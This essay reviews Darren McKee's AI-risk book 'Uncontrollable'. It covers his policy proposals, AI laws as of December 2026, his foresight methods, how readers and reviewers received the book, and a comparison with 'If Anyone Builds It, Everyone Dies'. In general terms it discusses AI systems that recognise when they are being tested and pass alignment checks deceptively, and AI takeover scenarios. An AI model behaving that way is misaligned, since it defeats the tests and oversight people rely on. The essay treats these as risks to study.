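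Apollo's experts were less settled than this suggests. When President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, Americans had about 15 minutes' experience of crewed spaceflight, and NASA spent another year arguing over which route to take to the Moon. But its engineers could settle arguments by testing, and a bad rocket usually failed visibly. An alignment method might pass every test on today's models and still fail on a system clever enough to recognise that it is being tested. Money alone won't fix that, but some of it could fund better ways to tell when a method has failed. McCluskey admits that McKee's chapter is uncomfortably close to an accurate picture of the leading safety plans.

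### Safe innovation or a halt

Other critics want McKee to go further. The Effective Altruism Forum reader who gave away copies of the book was sorry that it does not say "we need to shut it all down". This reader thought that without a fundamental breakthrough in alignment, the best bet was a global moratorium on AGI, an agreed halt to building more powerful systems. The reader granted that McKee's proposals on liability and evaluations could lead to a moratorium in practice if governments implemented them fully.

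Stricter plans already existed when the book came out. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system. It also proposed that developers show that risks were below an acceptable level before running critical experiments.

McKee explained in an online comment why the book doesn't call to "stop it all", after someone pointed out the omission. He thought it strategically better to argue for something desirable, safe AI innovation, than for something negative. He added that strong enough requirements might slow or restrict development anyway. He has since written that both approaches are unlikely to succeed, but that a range of safety policies is more likely to succeed than a call to stop.

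His reply depends heavily on how strict the requirements are. If a licence requires convincing evidence that people can control a superintelligent system, and nobody can supply it, the requirement amounts to a ban. If a licence requires only a completed set of tests, development continues much as before. Companies would have good reason to press for the weaker requirement, and a politician could support "safe innovation" without choosing between the two.

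McKee's 10% figure is hard to reconcile with this. If a phone had a 10% chance of killing its user, people would keep it off the market until the maker fixed it, rather than ask for a warning label and better liability rules. Goertzel suspected that McKee might ban AGI research if nobody could guarantee its safety. If McKee means the 10% literally, his analogy supports requirements strict enough to stop development for a while, even if he avoids saying so directly.

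### Advice to readers, and reasons for hope

McKee thinks readers can probably help most by contacting their political representatives. He also suggests talking to friends, volunteering, working in AI safety, or donating to groups such as the Center for AI Safety. For career advice, he refers readers to 80,000 Hours, an organisation whose reliability, McCluskey notes, later became controversial.

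One of McKee's reasons for hope is that uncertainty also leaves room for success, since nobody has shown that the unsolved problems are unsolvable. Another is that people are more likely to find solutions if they look for them. The reader who gave away copies found this part of the book a bit disappointing, but blamed the situation more than McKee. McKee told Greenberg that even a 10% chance of success would be worth trying for. These are reasons to make an effort, but they give little evidence about whether it will work.

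His precedents are better evidence, though none is a close match. He cites the landmine treaty, the repair of the ozone layer and the partial success in limiting nuclear weapons, and Goertzel says the book also uses the international bans on human cloning. Cloning people offered armies and investors very little, and manufacturers soon had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Nuclear weapons are the closest case, because states wanted them badly and inspectors could still track the scarce materials needed to make them, as they might track chips.

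### What has become law

By early December 2026, governments had adopted the milder proposals more readily than the strict ones. The main law is the European Union's AI Act, which LawAI describes as the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically for AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, that would each create a federal regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

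| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | EU law for the most capable general-purpose models; all three US proposals include them |
| Checks before training | California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety plans at this stage in 2024, but the governor vetoed it |
| Written capability predictions | No general legal duty; a voluntary EU code asks developers to estimate when they will reach higher levels of risk |
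| Licensing | The MONITOR Act, a US bill, would require approval before an advanced model's release |
| Liability | New EU product rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but the EU dropped a separate AI liability law; a US draft, the SAFE AI Act, would cover unintended harm to third parties |
| Compute governance | US export rules restrict where companies can sell the most advanced chips |
| Labels on AI content | Law in the EU and China |
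| Public research money | Some national programmes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but nothing on Apollo's scale |
| Moratorium | No international agreement |

Some politicians in Canada, McKee's own country, now support more than his book asks for. Several MPs and senators back ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls on Canada to negotiate an international regime prohibiting superintelligence. Connor Leahy, the group's US director, told a House of Commons committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders. In April 2026, he also warned a Senate committee about the risk of extinction. Another committee, which is studying AI's effects on the country, must submit its final report to the Senate by 31 December.

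## The book's scenarios, and how reviewers judged it

McKee's years as a foresight analyst shape how he writes about the future. Forecasters estimate the probability that an event will happen by a given date, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. They do best with long records, which is how insurers can price cover for a new driver. McKee told Clearer Thinking that nobody has such a record for superintelligence. He still wants forecasts, but also foresight, which means exploring several plausible futures without ranking them.

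In one exercise McKee described to Greenberg, analysts assume that AGI arrives in ten years and work out what must have happened first, then do the same for 20 and 30 years. They can also work forwards. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E appeared, an analyst might have noted that more people could make pictures, then that artists might lose paid work, and then asked what would follow from that. McKee sorts futures into five categories: possible futures, the widest group; plausible ones, which seem as if they could really happen; probable ones, which are the most likely; preferred ones, which people want; and preventable ones, which they hope to avoid.

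Greenberg asked how anyone can tell which scenarios are likely. McKee had no detailed method beyond looking at history and trends, and he granted that foresight doesn't lead to obvious policies. He values it because it exposes assumptions people didn't know they had. After an afternoon exercise, participants may just feel that they know less than they thought, though an exercise lasting months can restore some confidence. So a government might learn through foresight that its plan only works if AGI arrives after 2040, but it would still need a forecast to know how worried to be.

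### Surprises from the past

McKee asks readers to imagine being at home with their families in December 2019, reading *The World in 2020*, *The Economist*'s guide to the coming year. The guide covers politics, technology and the economy but does not mention a pandemic. Brookings' *The world in 2020 as forecast by The Economist* (2020) confirms the example, reporting that the issue closed on 5 November 2019 and that its editors had no idea what was coming. *Eight lessons for journalists and publishers on predicting the future* (Burrell, 2020) reports that Tom Standage, who edited the next guide, admitted that the pandemic had invalidated most of the 2020 edition's predictions. The guide had also missed the 2008 financial crisis, and HuffPost reports that its editor apologised for this a year later.

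McKee is a little hard on the editors, who went to press before doctors had identified the disease. They could have written that a pandemic was possible, but it may not have belonged in a guide to likely events. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% each year. A guide that never mentions one will be right in 49 years out of 50, yet the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 45%. The omission is a good argument for foresight, since a list of likely events leaves out unlikely ones that matter more than everything on the list. It is weaker evidence that nobody can see such events coming because, as McKee says, epidemiologists had warned for years that a pandemic would eventually come.

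Another of the book's examples starts in 2006, when US law put marijuana in its most restricted class of drugs. Someone predicts that within 15 years a government will give out free marijuana to get people vaccinated during a pandemic. McKee told Greenberg that this sounds ridiculous but happened in Washington State. In fact, the state only allowed shops to give marijuana away. In *LCB Allows "Joints for Jabs" Promotions to Support Vaccinations* (2021), the Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board announced that licensed shops could give one joint to any adult who got vaccinated at an in-store clinic. The permission, which shops had requested, lasted five weeks.

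McKee then imagines someone in the mid-2030s giving out free mushrooms to get people to download antivirus software during a worldwide cyberattack. He grants that this sounds absurd, but asks why it is any less plausible than the marijuana story would have been in 2006. One answer is that he picked the marijuana story because it more or less came true, while many other absurd predictions did not. His example shows that sounding absurd is a poor reason to dismiss a prediction, but it gives no reason to believe one. The parts of the marijuana story were also less absurd than the combination. Washington State had allowed medical marijuana since 1998, so an analyst in 2006 could have found both legalisation and a pandemic plausible without thinking to combine them.

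McKee also uses the Wright brothers' flight to show how close a supposedly impossible invention can be. He told Greenberg that we already live in an age of science fiction compared with almost everyone in history, so sounding like science fiction doesn't make an idea about AI less plausible. The *New York Times* had based its failed prediction on how long birds took to evolve wings, a poor guide to engineering. After some disappointing glider trials, Wilbur Wright guessed that flight was 50 years away. His guess was reasonable at the time but went out of date within months, because the brothers built a wind tunnel and found that some of the figures they had relied on were wrong. Forecasts about AI can go out of date just as fast, in either direction.

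In McKee's chess example, he can't predict the moves but is confident that he would lose, because the record of past games is so clear. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2,100 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 180,000 games. No such record exists for people against a superintelligence, so we can't use the example to estimate how likely we would be to lose. It does answer sceptics who refuse to worry until someone explains exactly how an AI would win.

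### Why the book has no takeover story

These examples are all short, and McKee has confirmed that the book has no extended scenario of an AI taking over. When he and Greenberg discussed the difficulty of writing one, Greenberg said that a vivid, specific story is very likely to be wrong, and critics can fairly say so, but that without one people have trouble imagining what the worry is. McKee agreed, and said he touches on this briefly in the book.

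If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a 26% chance. Yet readers tend to feel that added steps make a story more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break in relations alone.

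The same arithmetic makes it hard to refute a general worry by attacking one story. Suppose there are 100 different ways an AI could take over, each with a 0.1% chance, and no two can happen together. The total chance is 10%, and a critic who refutes one story reduces it only to 9.9%. To do better, the critic has to find a fault that many of the stories share. But critics can't look for a shared fault until someone describes at least a few of the stories, and the claim that an AI would win *somehow* gives them very little to test.

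Leaving out a takeover story protected McKee from one kind of criticism but exposed him to another. Peter McCluskey found that the book doesn't explain how a misaligned system ends up killing people, which a takeover story would have had to do. Foresight suggests a compromise, in which the author starts from real events and sketches several short futures without predicting any of them.

### Everyday examples and no jargon

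McKee usually opens a chapter with something familiar that works the same way as the AI safety idea he wants to explain. He uses music to show the power of intelligence, food poisoning to introduce risk, and weather forecasts to explain probability. He told Clearer Thinking that the book never mentions the orthogonality thesis (the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal) and leaves out the academic habit of listing what the author is *not* saying. Each chapter also opens with a short overview, and he took the idea of closing with key messages partly from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*.

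McKee also kept robots off the cover and mostly out of the text, since an AI doesn't need a body to be dangerous. Films such as *The Terminator* make the subject familiar, but he thinks they persuade some people for bad reasons and lead others to dismiss it as fiction.

A Goodreads reviewer who liked the book found the first few chapters slow and chapters 8 and 9 very dense, and noted that McKee relies more on expert judgement than on reasoning from first principles. The reviewer thought this an understandable choice for an accessible book, but it gives sceptical readers less help in checking whether the experts are right.

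### Praise, mostly from people who were already worried

On the book's cover, Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls it "captivating, balanced and remarkably up-to-date". The philosopher William MacAskill calls it the most accessible and engaging introduction to AI risk he has read, according to London Futurists' *What is your p(doom)?*, a podcast episode with McKee. The Amazon listing adds praise from Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs an AI risk programme at a Canadian think tank and recommends the book to policymakers. These endorsements are advertising, and they come from people who already took the danger seriously. Tegmark also heads the Future of Life Institute, which interviewed McKee about the book. Their praise is decent evidence that McKee describes the worry accurately, but not that he would convince doubters.

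McCluskey's review on Bayesian Investor is more useful because he argues with the book at length. He calls it "by far the best introduction to AI risk" for people who know little about AI, and estimates that its faults make it about 10% less valuable than an ideal book. Most of his complaints are about overconfidence, including in McKee's treatment of Asimov's laws. He found nothing clearly out of date after 14 months, which is unusual for a book on AI. The book also led him to rethink the subject, which left him slightly less worried about extinction. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 15% to 12%, and raised his estimate of the chance of a safe but disappointing future to 10%.

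The Charlatan praised McKee's smooth writing, his command of the material and the comic relief of the silly pictures that AI systems produce when they misunderstand a task. It thought the book repeated some ideas needlessly, given its lists of key messages.

Other readers mostly liked the book too. By July 2025 it had 60 ratings on Goodreads, more than half of them five stars, with an average of 4.2 out of 5. Listeners on Audible praised the clear metaphors, though one found McKee's narration "a little robotic" at normal speed. On Amazon, a Canadian reader thought the viewpoint very Western but found the argument convincing.

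The complaints are mainly about tone and balance. On Goodreads, Zarathustra Goertzel found the comparison with an exploding phone manipulative and recommended Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* as far more balanced. Another reader came away more open to the argument but thought the phone example hurt McKee's credibility. A third, who seems to have wanted the scenario McKee left out, complained that he spends the whole book saying superintelligence is as dangerous as nuclear weapons without knowing how it would cause harm or how to stop it.

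These reviews are few, and many come from McKee's own circle. Seven of the 23 reviews on Goodreads in April 2025 dated from the book's first two weeks, and all seven were favourable, including one by a friend of his. A later reviewer, a student hoping to work in AI safety, disclosed that McKee had provided a free audiobook, and an enthusiastic Audible reviewer describes him as a mentor. Even McCluskey heard about the book from William Kiely, who had told Goodreads users that if they read only one book about AI, it should be this one. Most of these people may well be right about the book, but hardly any of them were the uninformed, unworried readers McKee wrote it for. Goertzel was unconvinced before he read it and remained so afterward.

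The book's sales are also hard to judge. Its Amazon listing advertises it as a number one bestseller on Amazon's Canadian site, but such labels often mean that a book briefly led one category. In May 2024, six months after publication, the Kindle edition ranked about 824,000th in Amazon's US store.

### Comparison with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much better-known rival, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain why they expect powerful AI to be misaligned, tell a story in which an AI called Sable takes over, and argue for shutting down the race to superintelligence. McKee reviewed it critically, saying he had badly wanted to love it and see it replace his own book, but was disappointed. He also acknowledged a possible conflict of interest, since he considers *Uncontrollable*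 the better introduction for readers without a background in science.

McKee's main complaint is that the authors do not argue enough for such a drastic conclusion. Their audiobook lasts a little over six hours, while his lasts over ten without a scenario. He also thought their parables about aliens and brief explanations of evolution would lose readers who don't already enjoy science. As a foresight analyst, he had hoped for a scenario that started from real events and led to a range of outcomes, but found theirs closer to a science-fiction story. When others replied that a longer book would lose readers, McKee suggested shortening the scenario to make room to explain how the authors' policies would work.

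One commenter guessed that making the book 20% longer would lose about 20% of its readers and persuade perhaps another 5% of those who remained. If, for example, the short version had 1,000 readers and convinced 400, the longer one would have 800 readers and convince 45% of them, or 360. McKee strongly disagreed that so many people would give up. If only 5% did, the longer book would convince about 428 people, more than the short version. Neither of them had any data. Another reader, who had tried to read the book as a beginner would, liked its length and thought most newcomers would much prefer a clear story to McKee's extrapolations.

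Someone involved with the rival book, who had not read McKee's, answered that *Uncontrollable* did not appear to have worked, and that its quality was not necessarily the reason. McKee blamed its limited reach on his lack of a famous name, a large following and institutional support, and said that people who read it seem to like it. His explanation is plausible, since a self-published author is at a serious disadvantage however good the book is.

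Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was much kinder to the newer book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He called its first two parts the best available explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience, and said he knew of nothing else half as good. He disliked the third part, on what to do, and suggested skipping it. When McKee asked whether he had read *Uncontrollable*, Shlegeris said he had not and that McKee might be right about its merits, so his praise doesn't show which book is better. Another commenter on the review had given the newer book a 75% chance of replacing McKee's as his top recommendation, but still preferred McKee's after listening to it.

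Shlegeris thought the takeover story solid but doubted one detail, in which the company suddenly runs its AI on a vastly larger scale. He expected a real company to scale up gradually, but added that a careless one would probably still have ended badly. Greenberg had predicted this kind of objection to any specific story, and Shlegeris handled it well by asking whether the conclusion depended on the detail. His larger objection was that the authors say little about how different the world might be by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. By then, researchers may have years of experience with AI systems that misbehave. He later decided this fault was more serious than he had first thought, because he had to warn people about it whenever he recommended the book.

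McCluskey reviewed both books and found both overconfident, but he is harsher about the newer one. In his review *IABIED* (2025), he writes that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss plans for using AI to help align AI much too quickly. He thinks writing for a broad audience made their book a bit more effective at raising awareness but left a good deal of confusion.

As McKee pointed out, almost everyone in this argument was already worried about AI and was guessing how other people would react. He thought that testing different lengths of the same book would be nice but impossible. A smaller test looks feasible. Researchers could give randomly chosen newcomers a chapter from one book or the other, and ask them a month later what they remembered and whether they had changed their minds.
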